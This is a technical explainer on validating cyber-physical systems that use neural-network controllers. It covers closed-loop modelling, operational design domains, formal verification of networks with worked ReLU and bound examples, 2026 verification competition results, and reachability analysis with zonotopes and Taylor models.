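# Validating cyber-physical systems with learned controllers: formal guarantees, simulation testing and the gaps between them

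## The control loop, the learned part and the claims to be validated

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on a physical process. Cars, aircraft, robots, insulin pumps and chemical plants all contain examples. For decades engineers wrote the controlling software by hand and checked it against written requirements. More and more of these systems now include a neural network, a function with many numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until its outputs fit a body of data. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such a network. Validating a system with a learned controller means gathering good grounds for believing that the system will behave safely in the conditions it will meet. Engineers draw on control theory, software verification and statistics to do this, and regulators of cars and aircraft are still working out which evidence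 they will accept.

### From sensor to plant and back

A cyber-physical system works in a loop. Sensors take measurements, and perception software converts them into quantities relevant to the task, such as the distance to the car in front. The controller uses those quantities to choose an action. Actuators (brakes, motors, valves) carry it out, and the plant, the physical process under control, responds according to its equations of motion. The sensors then measure again. Controller and plant together form the closed loop, in which each action changes what the controller receives at the next step. An error may fade or grow over successive steps, and an engineer cannot tell which by studying the controller alone.

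Engineers usually analyse the loop with three models, as Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan explain in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The plant model describes the physics, the controller model represents the software, and the environment model contains the assumptions about everything the designers do not control, such as turbulence, the behaviour of other drivers, or the meals of a diabetic patient with an automatic insulin pump. The plant and controller models are typically deterministic, so the uncertainty is in the environment model, which allows any input within stated limits. The analysis does not examine inputs outside those limits.

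In a self-driving car's control loop, perception software interprets radar, camera and lidar (laser ranging) data, a planner chooses the car's motion, and a low-level controller operates the actuators. Developers now use neural networks for all three tasks. A network that detects pedestrians is a learned component rather than a learned controller because it does not choose the car's actions, but the braking still depends on its output.

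In an aircraft advisory system, the pilot is part of the control loop. VerticalCAS, a research model of an airborne collision-avoidance system, gives the pilot one of nine advisories every second, from "clear of conflict" to a strengthened climb or descent. It is one of the benchmarks in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), which presents the results of a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. The system consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes three numbers (the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation) and scores all nine advisories. The system issues the highest-scoring advisory, and the pilot acts as the actuator, with some freedom in how hard to climb or descend.

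With a robot arm, more of the difficulty lies in perception. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a service spacecraft that must capture a piece of debris using a camera, an arm and a gripper. Its software must find a suitable grasping point on the debris, a step for which a developer might well train a network. In a chemical plant, the sensors read temperature, pressure and flow, and the actuators are valves and heaters. A network there can replace an optimising controller that would take too long to run at every step. For one of the ARCH-COMP vehicle benchmarks, the designers trained a network of this kind with a "teacher", a model predictive controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

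### A cruise controller in numbers

The same set of benchmarks contains an adaptive cruise controller small enough to examine by hand. Two cars drive in one lane. The ego car, meaning the car under control, should travel at a set speed of 30 and keep a safe distance from the lead car. (Metres and metres per second are the natural reading of the units.) Each car's acceleration *a* follows the equation

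da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where *c* is the commanded acceleration and *v* the speed. The actual acceleration therefore approaches the commanded one with a lag of about half a second, less a little air drag. For the ego car the command comes from a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

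The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110, with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The ego car starts between 10 and 11, with a speed between 30 and 30.2. Neither is accelerating. Then the lead car brakes with a command of −2. For the next 5 seconds, in which the network makes 50 decisions, the gap must stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed.

The least favourable start has the lead car as far back as the ranges allow and the ego car as far forward and as fast:

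- smallest gap: 90 − 11 = 79
- largest required gap: 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28
- smallest starting margin: 79 − 52.28 = 26.72

The most favourable start leaves a margin of 48, and even the worst is fairly comfortable. A rough calculation from the equation above shows that an ego car that held a speed of 30.2 for the full 5 seconds would still end with a margin of about 15, because the lead car starts out faster and takes time to slow down. If it kept going at that speed, it would break the limit between the sixth and the seventh second. A network can therefore satisfy this requirement without braking at all, in large part because the window is only 5 seconds long.

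### Why ordinary software checking falls short

To check conventional safety-critical software, engineers write requirements, usually as "shall" statements, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test until the tests have exercised the structure of the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, find that nearly every step of this process fails for a neural network.

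Tracing is the first method to fail, because no reviewer can point to the weights and biases that keep the distance. The cruise controller's network has 1,821 of them if its five layers are hidden layers followed by a single output neuron. Test coverage is also worthless as a measure of how thorough the testing was. Testers of a conventional program can find untested behaviour by looking for unexercised branches, but every neuron in a network takes part to some degree in every calculation, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

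A deeper problem is that training data take the place of requirements. Engineers train a network on a finite set of inputs and outputs and expect it to generalise to inputs outside that set. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) points out that networks can respond wrongly even to slight changes in their inputs. When a network learns to copy a teacher, its effective specification is whatever the teacher did in the recorded situations. The recordings contain no rule that the gap between vehicles must never fall below a limit. If they include no driving on ice, the network still outputs an acceleration for an icy road, with no indication that the value is a guess.

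Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even very high accuracy on test data would not be enough to validate the system, because uncertainty and assumptions can get lost at each handover between perception, planning and action. Similarly, the network's output can meet its requirement while the plant fails to meet its own. Even if engineers establish that the cruise network always commands some braking when the gap is short and closing, the cars could still collide if the braking is too weak or comes too late. Tran and colleagues therefore separate work on the learned component alone from work on the whole loop, where the specification concerns the plant's state and the result depends on the physics as well as the network.

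The weights of most learned controllers no longer change once training has ended. The network is then an ordinary mathematical function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so mathematicians can prove properties of it even though it may be hard to interpret. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to begin its approvals with such frozen networks and to leave aside systems that go on learning in service.

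### Verification and validation

Verification is the attempt to prove that a model meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define the problem formally using a model M of the closed loop, a set X₀ of allowed starting states, a set of allowed input signals, and a specification φ. Verifying the model means proving that for every starting state x₀ in X₀ and every allowed input u, the behaviour y = M(x₀, u) satisfies φ. Falsification is the search for a single x₀ and u whose behaviour violates φ. If a tool finds no proof, or a search finds no counterexample, the system could still be either safe or unsafe.

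Validation means checking whether M, X₀, φ and the assumptions behind them are right for the real world. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the joint European and American committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning makes a similar distinction. Its verification process checks the trained model and the data against their requirements, while its validation process checks that the requirements themselves are correct, complete and suitable. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* uses the term more broadly, to include formal proof methods. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because a flawless verification can rest on a poor model. Farrell and colleagues describe a debris-capture project in which requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

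The cruise-control model omits the tyres and the road surface, so the ego car attains whatever acceleration the network commands, whether the road is wet or dry. A real car's stopping distance equals the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. From 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop, and one that manages only 4 on a wet road needs about 112. Worn brakes would also make the real deceleration fall short of the commanded one.

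The model also gives the network the exact distance to the lead car. If a radar overstated the gap by 20 metres in heavy spray, the network would respond to a margin that does not exist. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan include measurement noise in their diagram of a cruise controller and let the lead car's acceleration vary freely, whereas the benchmark fixes one braking command. The equations describe only two cars, so a third cannot cut in. A car that pulled in 40 metres ahead would violate the specification immediately, because an ego car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a gap of 52 metres. The model omits hills, bends and computing delays as well.

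The specification needs the same scrutiny. Sasaki and colleagues introduce it as a check for collisions, but the formula requires a gap of around 52 at the starting speed, so a car may violate it without being close to a crash. A time gap of 1.4 seconds may also be ample in dry weather and too short in wet. These limitations do no harm in a benchmark meant for comparing tools, but they matter if someone treats a proof about the benchmark as a finding about a real car.

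### The operational design domain

No one can validate a system for every condition, so designers state the conditions in which they intend it to work, called the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in its definition of the term for an automated driving system. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft global regulation, as summarised by the law firm Sidley, requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

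Conditions inside the domain can still be rare. The European regulation's category of critical scenarios covers unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability, such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles the cameras. The regulation also distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from those that arise with no fault in the system, such as a missed detection or the effects of fog. Learned components make the second kind a central concern. A network can fail to detect a pedestrian in the rain even when it computes its output correctly from its weights, so diagnostics for broken parts will not detect the error.

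The FAA treats any output a trained model produces outside the domain as unintended behaviour, so the rest of the system needs a way to detect when the domain has been left. There is no settled way to connect a domain described in terms of weather and roads to the inputs of a particular network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists this among the key open problems in the European approach to aircraft. The cruise-control benchmark avoids the problem because its domain is very narrow. It covers one manoeuvre in one lane, with each car's starting speed limited to a range 0.2 wide.

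### Four kinds of claim

Engineers can make four kinds of claim about such a system, and each can turn out false for different reasons.

A correct proof holds for every case in the model. At least one of the competition's tools has proved that the cruise controller keeps the gap above the limit for all 5 seconds from every start in the given ranges. A real car may still behave differently from the model, for example on a wet road. Proof methods are also limited by the size of the network. The Stanford AI Lab notes that methods which use knowledge of a system's internal design have improved for small networks but have not scaled to the large ones used in practice. It adds that engineers can test larger systems by treating them as black boxes, which they run without looking inside, but that this gives up formal guarantees.

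A result of "no failure found" applies only to the runs that were simulated. Ten thousand runs of the cruise controller test ten thousand starting points from a continuous range, and a dangerous one may lie between them. The strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was and whether the simulator could have produced the failure. Finding a failure is more useful, because engineers can replay it and fix the cause.

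A claim that the failure rate lies below some bound also requires knowing how often each condition occurs. The benchmark gives ranges for the starting positions but no probabilities within them, so nobody can derive a failure rate from it alone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats estimating the failure probability as a separate task from finding a failure or finding the most likely one. A bound on the failure rate is the only one of the four claims that can still hold when failures are known, provided they are rare enough.

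The remaining claim is that, during operation, a monitor will detect approaching danger and hand control to a simpler, trusted controller in time. Zheng and colleagues base their run-time protection scheme on this arrangement. Safety then depends less on the network, which may make mistakes, and more on the monitor and the fallback controller. On the cruise-controlled car, a monitor that reads the same radar as the network has the same 20-metre error, and a fallback that brakes hard works only where the road allows it. Makers who seek approval usually have to combine several of these claims in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim cannot be inferred from another. A proof over the benchmark's starting ranges does not give an accident rate for a winter's driving, nor does a low accident rate prove that the car will handle the next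 cut-in safely.

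## Proving input-output properties of the neural network

The narrowest formal question about a learned controller concerns one calculation by the network alone. Given a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, does every input in the region produce an acceptable output? Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

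for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P the condition that defines the region and Q the condition on the output. A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. For the cruise controller, P might say that the gap is below 40 and shrinking, and Q that the commanded acceleration is negative. Neither the plant nor the passage of time appears in the formula.

The most common input-output property is robustness. An engineer takes a recorded input, such as a photograph, and asks whether every input within a small distance ε of it gives nearly the same output or, for a classifier, the same label.

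### The ReLU function and its exact encoding

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result z, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An active ReLU (z above 0) outputs z, and an inactive one (z below 0) outputs 0.

Without the ReLUs, the network would be linear, and linear programming, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, would answer the question quickly. The network also becomes linear once it is fixed which neurons are active. Checking every combination would therefore give an exact answer, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

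An engineer can leave the choice to a solver by adding a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the output y exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. If the known range of z, from l to u, does not include both positive and negative values, the neuron is stable and does not need the variable a. Tight bounds l and u matter a great deal because the unstable neurons make the problem difficult.

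### NP-completeness

Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly when one exists, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Networks are this hard to analyse because they can encode logic problems. For the clause "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can have one such neuron for each clause, plus some that detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Deciding whether any input makes every clause true is then the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark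 built on this idea, SAT ReLU, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables.

The theorem is about the worst case, and individual problems can be easier. Four of the competition's tools answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly. Difficulty also depends on more than a network's size. The winning tool settled every question about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 about two image networks with fewer than 80,000 each. In practice, NP-completeness means that nobody can promise an answer for a new network by a given deadline. Retraining a network, or even just rewriting it, can turn an easy problem into a hard one. For another benchmark, Li and Nguyen rewrote networks to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, which made the same properties harder to prove.

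### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Most tools avoid the case-by-case analysis for as long as they can by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. If every output in the set is acceptable, the property holds. This method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when the network can violate it, provided the over-approximation is computed correctly.

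Interval arithmetic is the cheapest version. It carries a lowest and a highest value for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. A network with two neurons shows what goes wrong:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. In interval arithmetic, each ReLU has an input between −1 and 1 and an output between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. This bound is valid but loose, because x and −x cannot both equal 1. It is too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, even though that is true. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

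Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. In place of two numbers, it encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For an unstable neuron with z between l and u, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so

- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the two are added, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1, which is exact.

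For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, since ReLU(z) ≥ α·z for all z, but the choice can greatly affect the bound. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is x, which falls to −1. With equal slopes it is 0, which is again exact. The tool that won the competition, α,β-CROWN, is based on CROWN, a family of methods that pass such lines through whole networks. The α refers to adjusting these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bounds. Other tools enclose the possible values in different shapes, such as zonotopes (symmetric many-sided bodies) and star sets.

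### Branch and bound

Splitting the input range at x = 0 also solves the example, even with plain intervals. On the left half, the first neuron is inactive and y = −x. On the right half, the second is inactive and y = x. The upper bound is 1 on each half.

Linear relaxation did not need the split there, but it often does. One example is y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) on the same range, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The best upper bound the straight lines give, over all choices of slope, is ¾, so they cannot prove that y stays below 0.6. After a split at 0, the left half gives y ≤ 0. On the right half, the first neuron is active and equals x, and a lower line of slope ½ for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½, so y stays below 0.6 on the whole range.

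A typical modern tool automates this procedure:

1. It tries many inputs, often following the network's gradient towards a violation. Running the network confirms any counterexample.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole region. If these satisfy Q, the property holds.
3. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by assuming an unstable neuron active in one branch and inactive in the other.
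4. It repeats the work on each branch until every branch has a proof, one yields a counterexample, or time runs out.

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way of including the assumptions from step 3 in the bounds. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones. For ReLU networks, the procedure can be complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given unlimited time, because the problem becomes linear once every neuron's state is fixed. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues trace the field's methods to reachability analysis, optimisation and search. The leading tools now combine all three.

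### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The field's oldest benchmark is a neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises turns, whereas the VerticalCAS benchmark advises climbs and descents. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

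The software's designers also wrote down properties it should have. In Cordeiro and colleagues' version, Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can translate that into ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the scores.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, addressed these networks with a solver of the same name that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. The earlier approach treated every ReLU as an either-or condition, so the number of cases grew exponentially, as the follow-up *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method of linear programming. It satisfies the linear equations first and lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent.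 The solver then repairs these inconsistencies as it goes and splits a ReLU into cases only where it must, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a later framework for image networks. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the solver to study robustness, attributes much of the solver's speed to leaving alone the many ReLUs that don't matter for the property.

The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Four properties were checked on all 45 networks, and six more on one network each. Three tools answered every question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the prototype networks did not have all the properties checked. PyRAT, running on a graphics processor, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45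 questions.

### The state of the art in 2026

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered the year before, when the regular track had 16 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both years. The benchmarks change from year to year, so these totals cannot measure progress. The organisers list fixed benchmarks for that purpose among their ideas for future editions.

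In 2026 α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT third with 79%. Wehbe and Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a quick attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, still answered 46%.

Nearly a third of the questions came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, safeNLP, on which the top two tools scored 100%. The results of α,β-CROWN on selected benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues, show more variation:

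| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

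These percentages depend heavily on how the proposers chose the questions. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that plain CROWN could handle, leaving the harder ones. VGGNet16 looks easy partly because some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. All 36 answers on traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any sign classification robust.

Special training can make a network easier to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the runs timed out. But on small colour photographs, where every pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the better of two networks classified just 58% of the unaltered images correctly and was proved robust on 35%.

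Benchmarks closer to control use much smaller networks. One concerns Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles down. Its network has 275 parameters, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's properties.

### Wrong and unchecked answers

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, which cancels out 15 correct ones. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 incorrect results, which its author attributes to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and even α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers count wrong verdicts together with missing counterexamples, so these figures do not show how often a tool reported an unsafe network as safe.

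The organisers could not always have noticed either. They can check a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample, but for most questions they have no independent way to check a claim that a property holds. Such a claim earns full points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the extremes and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer openly describes these verdicts as unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct, including 115 on ACAS Xu.

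The results on the vision transformer benchmark are more doubtful. The tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while the next best tool managed 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound tools. ACT's higher score could therefore come from a better method or from a bug, and ACT did receive ten penalties on other benchmarks.

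Problems with known answers are a better test. SAT ReLU provides some, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers constructed to evade the usual attacks. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and Vibecheck found 39, while no other tool found more than 14. The winner's one penalty also came from SoundnessBench.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The standard file format for networks does not specify this order, and graphics processors and software libraries may change it from run to run.

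Cordeiro and colleagues cite two studies that exploit the gap between real-number proofs and floating-point computation. Jia and Rinard found floating-point inputs that break a property already proved over the real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. Networks that use whole numbers avoid part of the problem but need different proof methods.

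The competition tightened its rules on this point in 2026. A counterexample now counts against another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification exactly when the organisers run it. One that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but does not count against the proof. On a benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Both must therefore have disagreed with α,β-CROWN on at least one question. None of the three lost points, probably because the disputed counterexamples were within the tolerance.

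To guard against bugs in the verifier, some researchers have it produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Suppose the verifier reports that y ≤ 1.5 in the two-neuron example. For the right half, the proof could combine y = x and x ≤ 1 with the assumption that y > 1.5, which gives the contradiction 1 > 1.5. The left half works the same way, with −x in place of x. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the two halves cover the whole range, regardless of how the verifier found the split.

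Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can produce such proofs. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so other researchers used Imandra, a language suited to formal proof, to write a checker that calculates exactly but runs more slowly. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, and its organisers call this a longer-term goal. A checked proof would show that the verifier reasoned correctly about the network file, but not that the car's computer calculates the same function.

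### From a network property to a safe system

Engineers have to choose which inputs the proof covers. Ideally, these would include everything the sensors can deliver in service. For images, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, nobody has a precise mathematical description of that set, so engineers usually use small neighbourhoods around recorded examples. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, these neighbourhoods cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of 0.00025 degrees. Rain on a lens changes an image far more than that. If the recordings include no heavy rain, proving robustness around every one of them doesn't establish that the network works in heavy rain.

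Specifying the correct output is also hard. An expert can write a rule such as Property 3 for an ACAS Xu network because each input is a physical quantity, but no one can write "a pedestrian is in the road" as a condition on pixel values. Most image benchmarks therefore require only that the label stay the same under small changes, and a network that labels a pedestrian as a shadow can satisfy this requirement. Researchers have begun to include camera models in the proof. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even then, engineers must show that the network's property implies something useful about the physical quantities, and that this in turn implies the requirement on the whole system.

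For a controller, that last step has to account for time. Suppose a proof shows that a network's command never differs from an ideal one by more than a small amount, and that this error shifts the plant's state by at most 0.01 at each step. With the same network and proof, the total deviation never exceeds 0.2 in a plant that shrinks existing deviations by 5% per step, but can reach 26 after a hundred steps in a plant that enlarges them by 5% per step.

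## Computing every state the closed loop can reach

To extend a proof about a network to the car it controls, an engineer has to track the network and the plant together over time. A simulation does this for a single run from one starting state. Reachability analysis takes the whole set of allowed starting states and computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time under any allowed disturbance. If the reachable set never includes an unsafe state, no run from an allowed starting state can reach one.

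Computing exact reachable sets is seldom practical. After even one pass through a ReLU network, the exact set of outputs can consist of many flat-sided pieces, and Tran and Xiang point out that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. A closed loop passes its states through the network again at every step. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, and most of the work in designing them goes into limiting how much it grows.

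### One round for each command

A typical tool repeats four operations:

1. It encloses all possible current states in a set. In the first round, this is the set of allowed starting states.
2. It bounds the commands the network can give anywhere in that set, using methods such as linear relaxation.
3. It pushes the states and commands through the plant's equations for one control period.
4. It compares the result with the unsafe set. If the two do not touch, the result becomes the starting set of the next round.

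The cruise controller's 50 decisions therefore take 50 rounds. Between commands, the car keeps moving under the last command, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. The third operation must cover every instant of this period, because checking only the end could miss a brief violation earlier. If the requirement is to reach a goal rather than avoid a danger, the whole computed set must lie inside the goal at the required time.

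### How the computed set swells

A system with one state variable and no neural network is enough to show the main difficulty:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −0.5·x(k)

The controller removes half of x at each step. If x starts between 0 and 1, its true range after one step is 0 to 0.5, and the range halves at every later step.

Now suppose a tool bounds the command separately and forgets where it came from. With x between 0 and 1, the command u lies between −0.5 and 0. Adding the two intervals gives a range from −0.5 to 1. The lower end combines x = 0 with u = −0.5, although the controller gives that command only when x = 1. The error then feeds the next round:

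| Step | True range | Computed range | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 | −1.625 to 1.75 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.001 | −28.8 to 28.8 | 57.7 |

The computed set widens 1.5-fold per step, or about 58-fold in ten steps, while the real system settles down. The method is sound and every interval is correct, but it is useless here because it discards the fact that a large x produces a strong correction, which is what makes the controller work.

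### Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

The remedy is to describe the set so that x and u stay linked. If x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e ranges from −1 to 1, then the command u is −0.25 − 0.25e, with the same e. The sum x + u is 0.25 + 0.25e, so its exact range is 0 to 0.5.

A set of this form is a zonotope. In several dimensions, every point in it is the centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Zonotopes can represent boxes, slanted boxes and other flat-sided bodies that are symmetric about their centre. Linear equations turn one zonotope exactly into another. Boxes lack this property. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. If that box turns by another 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is twice as wide as the original square, although the square itself has not changed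 size. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect.

A real network rarely outputs exactly −0.5x. Suppose linear relaxation shows that its command always lies within 0.01 of that value. The tool then adds a new factor for the error at each step. The width halves and then grows by 0.02 each time, so it settles near 0.04 instead of growing without limit. The added factors make the description longer, so tools occasionally merge the smaller terms, which loses some precision.

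Zonotopes cannot represent curved or dented sets, and steering produces these quickly. A robot that drives 10 metres in a straight line, with a heading uncertain by half a radian (about 29 degrees) to either side, could end up anywhere on an arc. A zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so one that covers the arc must also include points as far as 1.2 metres short of it.

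A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, and can therefore follow such curves. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, apply the idea to the network as well and replace each neuron by a polynomial plus an error. The gain is easy to see for one ReLU with an input z between −1 and 1:

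- with a straight line, ReLU(z) = 0.5z + error, with an error between 0 and 0.5
- with a parabola, ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.5z² + error, with an error between 0 and 0.125

Taylor models are popular for handling the plant's differential equations. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Suppose a state x follows dx/dt = −x from a starting value x₀ between 0 and 1. The first three terms of the Taylor series give 0.905·x₀ after 0.1 seconds, and the remainder is the interval from −0.00017 to 0. The polynomial can be curved, and it preserves the dependence on the starting state. Because the remainder loses that dependence, it can grow over many steps, as the computed range does in the table above.

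### Splitting the starting set

When the computed set is still too loose, a tool can split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately, which gives a more precise result but takes longer. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes a trade-off in methods for neural controllers between computing time and conservatism, the amount by which the computed set exceeds the true one.

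In the one-variable example, splitting the starting range into ten boxes of width 0.1 narrows the naive result after one step to −0.05 to 0.55, close to the true range of 0 to 0.5. But each box still widens 1.5-fold per step and is 5.8 wide after ten steps. Keeping every box narrower than 0.1 after ten steps takes 577 starting boxes. If four state variables each needed that many, the total would be 577⁴, or about 110 billion.

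Splitting each of n dimensions into k pieces makes kⁿ boxes. Tool developers reduce the number by splitting only the dimensions that matter and by using tighter set representations, which need fewer splits. On one pendulum benchmark, the tool JuliaReach needed 12 boxes, while NNV, which uses star sets, needed 1,400, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

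### "Unknown" and "unsafe"

Suppose the unsafe states in the one-variable example are those below −0.4. After one step, the naive range of −0.5 to 1 overlaps them, although the true range of 0 to 0.5 does not. The tool can only report "unknown", because the computed set alone is not enough to determine whether the overlap comes from an unsafe run or from overestimation in the calculation.

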